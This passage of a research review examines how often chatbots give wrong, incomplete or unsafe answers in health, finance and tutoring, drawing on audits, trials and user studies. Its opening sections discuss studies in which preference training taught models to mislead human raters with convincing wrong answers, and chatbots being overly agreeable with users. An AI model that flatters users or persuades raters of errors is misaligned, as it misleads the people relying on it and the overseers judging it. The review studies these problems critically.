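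The cause is disputed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published by ICLR Blogposts, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code. They found that the training software had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to identify the right answer. The reward model did not see the story at all, so training could hardly teach the model to answer correctly, though it could teach it to sound convincing.

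Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the Chatbot Arena version with the full story available to both models. They also switched to the newer Llama 3.1 8B and had it reason before choosing. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model and the reasoning but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests access to the full story accounted for most of the gain.

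The critics did not repeat the tests with human judges, and they reran only one of the three versions. They accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead, but they think the original experiment exaggerates the effect of that incentive. Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information intentionally, because real raters also lack the time to check long documents.

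Frontier developers can give a reward model the whole document, so Wen and colleagues' results can't be used to estimate the size of the effect in those developers' chatbots. But a rater who judges a health answer without opening the cited guideline is in much the same position as the reward model that never saw the story. The comparison suggests that training on preferences can improve accuracy if the judge has the evidence, but can reward persuasive errors if it doesn't.

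Other results show why developers cannot rely on user ratings alone. Dora reports that the models ranked highest on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) were not necessarily the best at resisting hallucination. Stanford (2026) describes a study in *Science* that found chatbots too agreeable when giving advice about personal relationships. Users became less empathetic and more convinced that they were right, yet still preferred the agreeable chatbots. False statements are harder to define in personal advice, but developers have the same incentive to build chatbots that users prefer.

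### Checking facts without spoiling the conversation

There is also evidence that a checker can remove many invented details with little effect on how natural a conversation seems. *VeriSim* (Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that plays a patient so that researchers can test medical chatbots. The simulated patients may forget dates, use everyday words for symptoms or wander off the subject, as real patients do. Seven models acting as doctors made the right diagnosis 15 to 25 percentage points less often with these patients than with ideal ones.

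Making a simulated patient sound confused creates a risk of hallucination. A model told to be vague about chest pain might also report leg pain that isn't in the patient's record. VeriSim therefore checks each reply before sending it. A language model splits the reply into medical claims, and the software finds related terms in a large medical vocabulary. The model then compares the claims with those terms and the patient's record. If a claim appears to be invented, the system rewrites the reply, up to twice.

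| Version | Invented symptoms | Realism, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No checker | 24.2% | 4.18 |
| Checker without the medical vocabulary | 17.8% | 4.11 |
| Full checker | 6.7% | 4.05 |

The full checker removed nearly three-quarters of the invented symptoms and lowered realism by 0.13 points, though one sentence in the paper gives the drop as 0.09. Claude Opus 4.5 assessed the hallucinations in all three versions, and its judgements closely matched those of a doctor and a nurse on 300 conversations.

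Simulating a patient is easier than giving medical advice because the checker has a short record of everything the patient is supposed to know. A chatbot advising a real patient needs medical knowledge that no single document contains, and it often lacks the patient's full history. Vague language also makes a simulated patient more realistic, but an adviser who is vague about a dose is less useful. The result is more relevant to a chatbot with a similarly narrow reference, such as one that explains a single bank's fees.

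### Which conflicts are unavoidable

The conflict between completeness and accuracy is partly unavoidable because each extra claim can be wrong, including in the longer answers that reasoning models give. A better model can still make fewer errors while giving nearly as much detail, as GPT-5-thinking did compared with o3.

A strict length limit also forces the chatbot to leave something out, though the developer can influence what. An answer about paracetamol could drop the explanation of how the drug works before it drops the warning about cold remedies. Grounding can also make an answer less complete. If the documents cover only part of a question, the chatbot must either leave the rest unanswered or go beyond its sources.

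A reply can be both warm and accurate, as in "I'm sorry your head still hurts, but please don't take more than eight tablets in 24 hours." The errors in warm models probably come from training text in which sympathy and agreement often occur together, or from raters who reward both. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of kind disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, but they did not test either remedy.

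The results from FaithDial and TEA-Bench suggest that the conflict between fluency and grounding is also avoidable. Brevity can still conflict with grounding, because fully correcting a false premise takes space, but a developer can train or instruct a chatbot to give a short reply such as "I can't find any such rule."

The table brings together the measured effects. Their sizes can't be compared directly, because the studies used different tasks and scales.

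| Change | Measured effect | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| More fluent and useful-seeming answers | Less accurate citations | Four search chatbots in 2023 |
| Access to tools | Hallucination rate down from 43% to 25%; fluency up from 85.9 to 89.3 out of 100 | Simulated emotional support (Sui and colleagues) |
| Training for warmth | 7.4 points more errors, or 11.9 when users expressed sadness | Five models on general and medical questions (Ibrahim and colleagues) |
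| Instruction to be brief | 11 of 17 models significantly worse, by up to 20% | Misleading questions based on satire (Le Jeune and colleagues) |
| Answers about 45% shorter | HealthBench score down from 57.0 to 53.2, with fewer factual errors on a separate test | GPT-6 Sol compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Training on preferences | People accepted 18 to 24 points more of the wrong answers; cause disputed | Story questions and programming (Wen and colleagues) |
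| Checking claims against a record | Invented symptoms down from 24.2% to 6.7%; realism down from 4.18 to 4.05 out of 5 | A system that plays a patient (Mansouri and colleagues) |

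## Expert reviews of chatbot answers in health, finance and education

An automated test can catch a wrong dose, but it may miss advice that is accurate yet unsafe to follow. In an expert review, researchers ask chatbots realistic questions and have doctors, financial specialists or teachers grade the answers. The method is slow, so many reviews cover only a few hundred answers. In health alone, recent studies found shares of faulty answers ranging from about 6% to more than 60%.

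### Why reviews of similar chatbots disagree

Much of the variation comes from how broadly graders define a bad answer. Draelos and colleagues put 222 patients' questions to four chatbots. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), a paper on automated grading of medical answers, reports that 5% to 13% of the answers were unsafe, depending on the chatbot. The share of the same answers judged "problematic", a broader standard, ranged from 21.6% for Claude to 43.2% for Llama, according to *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*.

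Graders also have to decide whether an incomplete answer is wrong. For example, a chatbot might give the correct paracetamol limit without warning that some cold remedies also contain the drug. A reviewer checking for false statements will pass this answer, but one checking whether a patient with a cold could safely follow it may not.

The mix of questions also affects measured accuracy. *Assessing the Accuracy and Readability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Responses* counted an answer about oesophageal cancer as accurate if its average score was at least 4. Accuracy on 25 questions ranged from 36% for Gemini to 88% for DeepSeek. Some clinical areas had more questions than others, and when the researchers reweighted the questions to account for this, ChatGPT's accuracy rose from 72% to 84.4% for the same answers.

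Sometimes the answer key is wrong. According to Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard*, which ranks models on diagnosis, the company revised its test because about two-thirds of the answers penalised under the earlier scoring were judged safe in a literature review.

Finally, reviews go out of date quickly. One study in this section appeared in October 2025 but tested ChatGPT as it was in 2023, and another appeared in October 2026 but used answers from August 2025.

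### The audit behind a newspaper headline

Houston (2026) reported in *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?*, a June article in *The Irish Times*, that a fifth of the answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek in a test were "highly problematic". The chatbots and the figure match those in an audit that *BMJ Open* published in April.

BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* describes a February 2025 test in which researchers asked five chatbots 50 questions each about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. The researchers called an answer problematic if it could plausibly lead a lay person to an ineffective treatment or to harm. Of the 250 answers, 30% were somewhat problematic and 20% highly problematic. The chatbots refused to answer only twice, and none produced a fully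 accurate list of references.

The researchers wrote the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gives the example "How much raw milk should I drink for health benefits?", which contains a false premise. The researchers acknowledge that this approach may have exaggerated how common bad answers are. Penn State researchers found that nearly 76% of answers to everyday health questions were accurate. The two studies' figures can't be compared directly because their questions and grading differed.

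In the *BMJ Open* audit, open-ended questions, which typically asked for a list, produced 40 of the roughly 50 highly problematic answers. Closed questions, which often had one correct answer, produced the rest. A multiple-choice test could therefore miss most of the worst advice.

Accounts of the audit differ on Grok. BMJ Group reports that 58% of Grok's answers were highly problematic, while Rayo's *New study* reports 58% as the share of all problematic answers, compared with 52% for ChatGPT and 50% for Meta AI. Rayo's version is more plausible because it fits the overall average of 50% and BMJ Group's own statement that answer quality did not differ significantly between chatbots.

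### Measuring harm from what a model leaves out

The most detailed study of harm is *First, do NOHARM* (2025), which Wu and colleagues expanded in 2026. They chose 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, from questions that primary care doctors had sent electronically to specialists at Stanford Health Care, and changed details to protect the patients. They also made ten variants of each case by adding or altering facts that should not affect the advice, for a total of 1,100 tasks.

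For the 100 cases, the team collected 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a blood test, starting a drug or sending the patient to an emergency department. Three doctors, at least two of them specialists, independently rated each action from 1 to 9 according to whether its expected benefits outweighed its harms. Leaving out an action that scores 7 or more is an error of omission, and recommending one that scores 3 or less is an error of commission. An error counts as severe only if all three doctors rated it as severe.

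The doctors did not read every answer. A language model compared the answers with the doctors' ratings. The team checked 1,410 of the model's judgements against those of three physicians, and the model agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with one another (kappa of 0.80 versus 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement).

The researchers tested 20 general-purpose models and four clinical tools that retrieve medical sources. Depending on the system, following the advice directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. The clinical tools did better than the general-purpose models. Every model did better than a control that recommended nothing, which could have caused severe harm in about 37% of cases.

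One case illustrates an error of commission. A 68-year-old woman with advanced skin cancer had a severe reaction to an infusion of the drug nivolumab and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose, contacting her cancer specialist and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead suggested going ahead with the next infusion, more slowly and with drugs to prevent a reaction. Its answer might well have passed a check for hallucinations, because it was fluent, included careful monitoring and invented no facts about the patient.

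The severe-harm rates don't measure hallucination or how often patients would come to harm. The grading model was strict and often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without being told. Some tests also asked for answers of about 200 words, which limited how much a model could include. The advice could still be dangerous if a reader treated it as complete.

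How much a model leaves out also depends on the subject. *IatroBench* (2026) scores the harm caused by omissions from 0 to 4, with 4 the worst. In one scenario about harm reduction, which means making a risky behaviour safer, GPT-5.2 scored 4, while four of the other five models scored 1. GPT-5.2 scored 0 on several other scenarios. A single average for medical safety would hide these differences.

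*First, do NOHARM* also tested 101 American generalist physicians on six cases each, as a human baseline. They could use only ordinary internet searches and reference works for some cases, and GPT-5.4 for others. They scored higher with the AI, but still lower than many AI systems working alone, partly because they left out useful suggestions that GPT-5.4 had made. The scoring rewards comprehensive plans, and the researchers acknowledge that generalists may not see every item of counselling or follow-up as part of their job.

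The researchers also had models review each other's answers. This scored 2.6 percentage points higher on the study's main measure than having models review their own answers, which fits the finding that different models often make different mistakes. But the gains depended on a strong model doing the final review, and some combinations did worse than a single model.

### Answers for people with heart failure

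Qin, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative quality, readability, and factual reliability of four publicly accessible chatbot systems*, asked each of four chatbots 108 simpler questions of the kind that patients ask about heart failure. They requested concise answers that a patient could understand. Two reviewers trained in heart surgery checked all 432 answers against an American clinical guideline and other evidence. They looked for clinically meaningful statements that were unsupported, contradicted the guideline, applied a recommendation too broadly or could mislead a patient. The two reviewers agreed closely before discussing their differences (kappa 0.84).

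The reviewers found at least one such statement in 40 answers, or about 9%.

| Chatbot | Web search | Answers with a hallucination | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Off | 6 of 108 | 5.6% | 2.6–11.6% |
| ChatGPT | Off | 8 of 108 | 7.4% | 3.8–13.9% |
| Copilot | On | 10 of 108 | 9.3% | 5.1–16.2% |
| Perplexity | On | 16 of 108 | 14.8% | 9.3–22.7% |

The two chatbots that searched the web had higher error rates than the two that did not, though only Perplexity's differences from DeepSeek and ChatGPT were statistically significant. The chatbots also used different models, so searching may not have caused the errors. Still, web access did not guarantee accuracy, even on a common condition with well-known guidelines.

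The reviewers classed none of the errors as high severity, meaning likely to encourage unsafe action or delay emergency care, but some were moderate and could have influenced how a patient used medicines or supplements. Missing information did not count as a hallucination. Reviewers scored the completeness and organisation of the answers separately, and no chatbot's average reached the "excellent" range on one of the two scales. The same answers might have looked considerably worse under NOHARM's rules on omission.

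Rankings from such audits may not carry over to another subject. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, a November 2026 study, found inaccurate or misleading statements in 8 of 44 answers to questions about a wrist injury. Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash gave four of these answers each, while ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity gave none. Perplexity had done worst on heart failure a year earlier. It may have improved, but the result could also be chance, because each chatbot answered only 11 questions. A chatbot with errors in 20% of its answers would still have about a 9% chance of answering 11 questions without one.

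### Physicians and ChatGPT on drug questions

The heart-failure audit doesn't show how often a doctor or nurse would have made similar mistakes. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025) compared a chatbot's answers with human ones. Hannover Medical School in Germany runs a service that answers questions about medicines, mostly from hospital doctors. The researchers entered 70 consecutive questions from 2023 into ChatGPT 3.5, then the free version. Three doctors with different levels of experience compared ChatGPT's answers with the service's.

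| Grader | ChatGPT answers with wrong information | Physicians' answers with wrong information |
|---|---|---|
| One year of experience | 45.7% | 5.7% |
| Four years | 32.9% | 7.1% |
| Specialist with 23 years | 55.7% | 17.1% |

All three graders preferred the physicians' answers in at least 97% of cases. But they often disagreed about which answers contained errors, and the specialist found the most errors in both groups. A study with one grader could have reported an error rate of 33% or 56% for the same chatbot, depending on who graded it. The graders' comments show that they sometimes counted missing information as an error.

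ChatGPT's worst mistakes were false statements. It described Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller, and tazobactam, which doctors give with an antibiotic, as a sedative. The physicians' most important errors were omissions, such as not warning that taking the blood pressure drug ramipril with potassium can raise potassium to a dangerous level. Length was a poor sign of quality, since ChatGPT's answers had a median of 186 words, compared with 77 for the physicians'. Fluency was not much better, since one of the three graders saw no significant difference in the quality of the language.

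The graders did not know which answer came from ChatGPT, but they guessed correctly in almost every case, so their opinions of AI could have influenced their marks. They were also among the study's authors. The questions were in German and often contained medical abbreviations, which may have disadvantaged the old model.

Other comparisons reached the opposite conclusion. Krichevsky and colleagues describe a Danish study of 49 questions from clinicians, in which graders rated ChatGPT 3.5's answers as equal to or better than the physicians' in 80% of cases, and version 4.0's in 98%. These graders, however, knew which answers came from ChatGPT. The two studies' results for the same model are too far apart for either to establish how it compared with physicians in general.

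### Questions chosen to make models fail

Pan and colleagues, whose seven categories of medical hallucination appeared at the start, tested 15 models on 131 physician-refined prompts that had already made GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 hallucinate. The nine proprietary models hallucinated on 62.6% of the prompts on average, and the six open-source models on 72.5%. The paper's summary gives a rate above 74%, which can't be the average for all 15 models because it is higher than both group averages. Weighting the groups by size gives an overall average of about 67%.

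These rates come from cases chosen for their difficulty, so they don't represent typical use. An automated detector graded the answers, and it was right on only 81.9% of a set of 260 examples. The comparison between models is more informative than the rates themselves. False or outdated facts, the most common type of error, appeared in 29% of answers from the proprietary models and 49% of those from the open-source ones.

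Kim, Jeong and colleagues had earlier compared medical models with general-purpose ones that were mostly much larger. Pan and colleagues instead compared Google's MedGemma with Gemma 3, the general-purpose model behind it, and found that MedGemma did significantly better in every category of hallucination. Medical training seems to have helped this model. Reasoning models did slightly worse than the others overall (68.7% compared with 64.7%) because they more often built on an early false premise, but they made fewer unsafe recommendations.

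In another part of the study, software took medical exam questions that each model had answered correctly and changed them over as many as five rounds to make the model answer wrongly. The changes included adding a distracting story, a misleading hint or a physically impossible measurement. About 94% of the answers eventually became wrong, and even o4-mini, the most resistant model, failed on 69%. The software kept trying until a change worked, so these figures measure how often a determined attacker succeeds. A patient who mentions one irrelevant symptom is a much milder test. Still, patients do ramble, misremember readings and suggest their own diagnoses, so the result is a reason not to treat a high exam score as proof of reliability.

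### Advice about money

Finance has fewer expert reviews. One of the largest came from Saturn, a company that sells financial software. In September 2026, it published a test of 18 models on 121 questions and reported that 57% of the answers were wrong or incomplete. Saturn could benefit if financial firms concluded that general-purpose chatbots were unreliable, so an independent group should repeat the test before anyone relies on the exact figure.

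The 57% figure also combines wrong answers with incomplete ones, which have different consequences. A saver who gets a wrong answer, such as the pension reply that added "each year", has no reason to ask anything more. If the answer is right but leaves out the tax on further withdrawals, a follow-up question might reveal the gap. Better prompts or longer answers might solve much of the problem if most of the 57% were incomplete, but correcting wrong rules would require better sources.

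Researchers at the University of Georgia found that AI tools gave inconsistent financial advice. Comparing tools can reveal errors even when nobody knows the right answer. If two chatbots give different limits for the same tax allowance, at least one is wrong. Disagreement about how much of her savings someone should put into shares is harder to interpret, because the best choice depends on her debts, her age and how much she could afford to lose, and two qualified advisers might also disagree. Tools that agree may still be wrong, since they may all have learned the same outdated rule.

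In 2025, the British consumer group Which? put 40 questions about money, law, health, consumer rights and travel to six AI tools, and its experts scored the answers. Perplexity scored highest, at 71%, and Meta AI lowest, at 55%. One question was about how to invest an annual ISA allowance of £25,000, although the limit for these tax-free accounts was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot did not point out the mistake, so someone who followed their advice could have paid in more than the rules allowed.

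The ISA question is a good model for further tests. It has a definite answer, an ordinary saver could plausibly ask it, and it contains an error that a chatbot is likely to overlook in trying to help. But the test's 40 questions covered five subjects and only a handful were about money, so the scores are weak evidence about the quality of financial advice.

### Hints and explanations for pupils

A tutor's reply has to be mathematically correct, but it should also identify what the pupil misunderstood and help without giving the solution away. These last two requirements have no close equivalent in a medical answer.

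In a 2024 study, Pardos and Bhandari had ChatGPT write help for algebra and statistics problems. The help failed their quality checks on 32% of the problems. They then generated several solutions to each problem and kept the most common answer, which reduced the failures to nearly zero in algebra and 13% in statistics. The algebra errors evidently varied from one attempt to the next, so choosing the most common answer removed them.

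Correct final answers do not guarantee correct tutoring. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2025), Gupta and colleagues tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview, on college algebra. The models got 85.5% of the final answers right. People then played students and asked the models for help. The researchers judged that 90% of these conversations contained high-quality teaching support, but only 56.6% were entirely correct. Many conversations must have looked like good teaching but contained a mistake, which a student still learning the method would find hard to notice.

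Newer models solve school algebra much more reliably, so mistakes in diagnosing a pupil's error may now matter more than mistakes in calculation. For example, a pupil might think that (x + 3)² is x² + 9. If a tutor replies "Check your arithmetic", it has said nothing false, but the arithmetic was fine and the pupil still doesn't know about the missing 6x. If it writes out the full, correct solution instead, the pupil may copy it and make the same mistake in the next question.

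Maurya and colleagues (2025) collected 192 conversations in which a pupil had made a mistake or was confused about one. They had people judge replies from language models and human tutors on eight criteria, including whether the reply recognised the mistake, located it, offered useful guidance and avoided revealing the answer. GPT-4 was good at recognising mistakes but often revealed the answer. Quick, direct answers normally help patients and savers, but in tutoring they can prevent pupils from learning to solve the problem themselves.

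### How the three fields compare

Omission is the main danger in NOHARM, but false facts were the most common problem in the red-teaming study. The difference probably comes largely from how the tests were designed. Doctors who consult a specialist need a complete plan, so NOHARM penalises gaps. The red-teaming study used prompts that had already led older models to make false statements. In finance, the examples point to misstated rules and false premises, but no published count is detailed enough to rank them. Tutoring reviews have found errors in intermediate steps, poor diagnosis of students' difficulties and answers given away too soon.

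Only health has substantial comparisons between chatbots and professionals, and the results seem to contradict each other. The physicians in Hannover easily beat ChatGPT, while the American generalists did worse than many AI systems. One reason is that chatbots improved in the nearly three years between ChatGPT 3.5 and GPT-5.4. Another is that the physicians worked under different conditions. In Hannover, specialists typically spent 30 to 120 minutes on an answer, and a senior physician approved it. The American physicians worked alone on questions outside their specialty. A chatbot can therefore be a poor replacement for an expert service and still be better than what a patient's own doctor could look up in the time available.

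Maurya and colleagues included human tutors, but most of the expert evidence on tutoring covers mathematics and models that are now old. Much less of it covers history essays, languages or science practicals, where a reviewer can't check a hint by solving an equation.

Finance has the weakest baseline. Without knowing how often qualified advisers would give a wrong or incomplete answer to Saturn's 121 questions, nobody can say whether the chatbots' 57% is worse. Many savers would otherwise search the web or get no advice, so a fair study would include those options too. It could give the same pension and tax questions to chatbots, regulated advisers and ordinary savers with a search engine, then have graders record false statements and omissions separately, without knowing who wrote each answer.

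## Studies of people who use chatbots to decide or learn

An expert who grades a chatbot's answer usually starts from a complete question and knows the subject. Patients, savers and pupils may leave an important fact out of their question, miss an error or ignore good advice. Several experiments have measured how much of a chatbot's accuracy remains when such people use it.

### Members of the public with medical scenarios

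In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, an Oxford-led randomised study, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in Britain medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to name conditions that could explain the symptoms and choose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, often a search engine.

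| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |
| People using their usual methods | About 47% | No significant difference from people using a model |

People who used a chatbot were worse than the control group at naming a condition and no better at deciding what to do. Much of the 60-point gap between the models and their users came from poor communication. GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of its conversations, so roughly half of the loss occurred in conversations where the model never suggested a right answer. The other half occurred because users did not accept the right answer when the model suggested it.

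The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. According to Nature Asia (2026), participants often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, but the models also sometimes gave misleading or incorrect replies. Two participants described almost the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but one was advised to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

By contrast, the models chose the wrong care in about 44% of cases even when given the full scenario, and their users did only about 12 percentage points worse. Better communication alone would therefore not have made that advice reliable.

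Bean and colleagues also had a language model play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. Tests with simulated users, such as HalluHard and MedRoundsQA, may therefore miss some of the problems real users have. The study was also artificial in that participants read about symptoms instead of feeling them, and all three models it tested are now old.

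One possible remedy is a chatbot that asks for the missing details. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) tested this in an experiment offered to 5,960 American adults through the Google Health app. Two versions of a chatbot led people through set steps to prepare for a medical appointment, while a control chatbot had minimal instructions. Clinicians rated the structured conversations as more comprehensive and better suited to each patient's circumstances, and rated safety similarly high in all groups. Participants who used the structured versions more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask. But they answered the survey right after the conversation, so the results don't show whether their appointments went better.

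### AI warnings during clinic visits in Kenya

Instead of a chatbot, Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, uses AI Consult, a tool that runs on GPT-4o and checks clinicians' notes during a visit. It shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians can ignore a yellow signal but have to acknowledge a red one before continuing. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert about his fast heart rate prompted the clinician, Vyonne Njeri, to listen to his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

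Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied nearly 40,000 visits to 15 Penda clinics, where about half of the clinicians were randomly given an AI decision-support tool. Independent doctors rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used it. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. For every 100 visits, about 5.5 fewer had a diagnostic error and about seven fewer had a treatment error.

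The benefit depended on getting clinicians to respond. In the first month, 35–40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, whether or not the clinician could see the alerts. The reduction in treatment errors that month was only 4%, which could have been chance. Penda then made the tool faster, coached its staff and showed clinicians how they compared with their colleagues. The share of visits ending with unresolved red alerts fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at about 40% among those who couldn't.

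OpenAI funded this study, and several of its employees took part. The raters agreed only modestly about which visits contained errors (kappa of 0.22 to 0.29). They judged care from written notes, and the tool encouraged clinicians to write longer ones, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care.

A later trial at Penda, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, measured patient outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as death or symptoms that had not cleared up. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group.

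After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower in the AI group, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Michigan Public reported the 23% as a decrease in treatment failures, although the AI group had slightly more failures. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told the broadcaster that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

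Experts again rated the AI group's notes more highly for diagnosis and treatment. Yet there was no clear difference in whether patients received the right antibiotics or a new diagnosis of high blood pressure. This fits the suspicion that the tool improved records more than care. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* quotes a different explanation from the co-author Alastair Denniston, who points out that many common illnesses get better by themselves, so even much better decisions may hardly change patients' outcomes.

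In the same trial, an expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and how clinicians responded to them. It rated 918 alerts as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed 195 alerts fully, 573 partly and 232 not at all, and the panel considered 716 of these decisions unjustified. At least 634 of the 716 must have concerned alerts that the panel had rated safe, because only 82 alerts had a lower rating. Clinicians in these clinics failed to act on good advice more often than they followed bad advice.

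Simply giving doctors a chatbot may achieve less. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases for an hour. Those who could use a language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only conventional resources. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the group with only conventional resources. Like the members of the public in Bean's study, these physicians gained little from a system that did well by itself. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that other research has found larger benefits when doctors were trained to use AI or the tool was part of their normal work, which is consistent with Penda's experience.

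### Investors who could not tell good advice from bad

Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, recruited 64 people interested in investing and used the data from 60. Participants played investors described in short narratives, such as a cautious person who wants regular dividends. A chatbot based on Llama 3.1 8B asked about the investor's preferences, then discussed shares in four companies. Participants ranked the shares by how much they wanted to buy them, and the researchers compared these rankings with ones based on a financial expert's scores.

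The chatbot correctly identified 70% of the investors' preferences on average, compared with 85% for a human expert who held a small number of the same conversations. It did worst with the investor willing to take risks, identifying 53% of preferences compared with the expert's 89%. Some participants gave wrong answers because they confused terms such as "growth" and "value" shares. The chatbot also made faithfulness errors by recording preferences that conflicted with what the participant had told it.

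The table shows how closely participants' rankings matched the expert's. A score of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order. The last two columns split the conversations by whether the chatbot had identified more than half of the preferences.

| Adviser | All conversations | Most preferences identified | Half or fewer identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not personalised | 0.11 | – | – |
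| Personalised | 0.31 | 0.48 | −0.23 |
| Personalised and extroverted | 0.12 | 0.24 | −0.29 |
| Personalised and conscientious | 0.26 | 0.37 | −0.03 |

Personalised advice helped when the chatbot had profiled the investor correctly, but was associated with poor choices when it had not. The chatbot may not be the only cause of those choices, because a participant who misunderstood the terms could both answer its questions wrongly and rank the shares badly.

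Participants barely noticed the difference in quality. They rated the personalised and ordinary advisers similarly for trust, usefulness and understanding their needs. Only the information provided was rated significantly higher for the personalised adviser. Participants were also more willing to use the extroverted adviser again than the conscientious one (5.5 versus 4.9 out of 7), although their rankings were further from the expert's after talking to it. The study's summary reports greater satisfaction with the extroverted adviser, but the difference in overall satisfaction was not statistically significant.

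The gap between 0.12 and 0.26 could easily be due to chance, because each comparison had only about 30 people and each ranking only four shares. The finding that users could not recognise worse advice is more reliable, and it matches the results of the experiments on warmth. A bank that judged its adviser by customer ratings alone would probably not notice if the adviser were misreading its customers.

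Nobody in this experiment risked their own money. PBS News' *When managing your money* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults in which 19% said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice. The survey came from Pearl.com, which offers professional services and so has a commercial interest in the result. A loss also doesn't prove the advice was false, since sensible investments can fall in value.

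### Lessons with errors planted in them

*Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (2025) tested whether learners notice false statements. Tiffany Li and her team built a chatbot for an online course in introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors. The 177 participants could consult a textbook and search the web. Every reply had a button for reporting problems, and participants earned a small bonus for using it.

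*Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (Stevens News, 2025) reports that learners had only about a 15% chance of reporting a chatbot's error. Learners who encountered the errors got 25–30% of the related practice problems right, compared with 60–66% for a group whose chatbot made none. The study was a quasi-experiment, so other differences between the groups may have contributed to the gap, but the gap is very large and the errors were on the same topics as the problems.

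Many learners checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already knew, which doesn't work when someone knows little or has learned the wrong thing. Others assumed that the chatbot knew better. People who trusted the chatbot less reported more errors, while non-native English speakers and people with less experience of chatbots reported fewer. Practice scores fell most among women and people who knew little statistics. Li suggests that teachers introduce such chatbots later in a course, after students have learned the basics.

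Noticing a mistake doesn't always make a student more careful. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), computer science students reported five mistakes by tutors they believed were human and five by tutors they believed were AI. They usually explained the mistakes away or played them down, especially if the tutor admitted the error. One student's AI tutor accepted an answer that got backwards which items a program removes from a list. The student realised this only after seeing model answers, and said that AI "doesn't remember a lot".

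### Mathematics practice with and without a chatbot

A chatbot can also harm learning without telling a pupil anything false. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. The experiment took place in about fifty classes in autumn 2023, with four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some students practised with GPT Base, which resembled ordinary ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, which had the solutions in its instructions and was told to give hints rather than answers. A control group had no chatbot.

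| Group | Practice grades compared with the control group | Later grades without a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | Harm largely avoided |

Both chatbots used GPT-4, which made many errors by today's standards. The Hechinger Report reported that the chatbot answered only about half of the problems correctly. Its method was wrong 42% of the time, and its arithmetic was wrong 8% of the time. These errors may have contributed to the lower grades. However, many students just asked for the answer, and the researchers think relying on the chatbot as a "crutch" stopped them from practising the skills they needed later.

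Comparing the two chatbots can't separate these explanations, because GPT Tutor both had the correct solutions and withheld them from students. A third version that gave correct answers on request would help. If its users also did badly on the later test, better accuracy would not be enough.

### Tutors who approve every message

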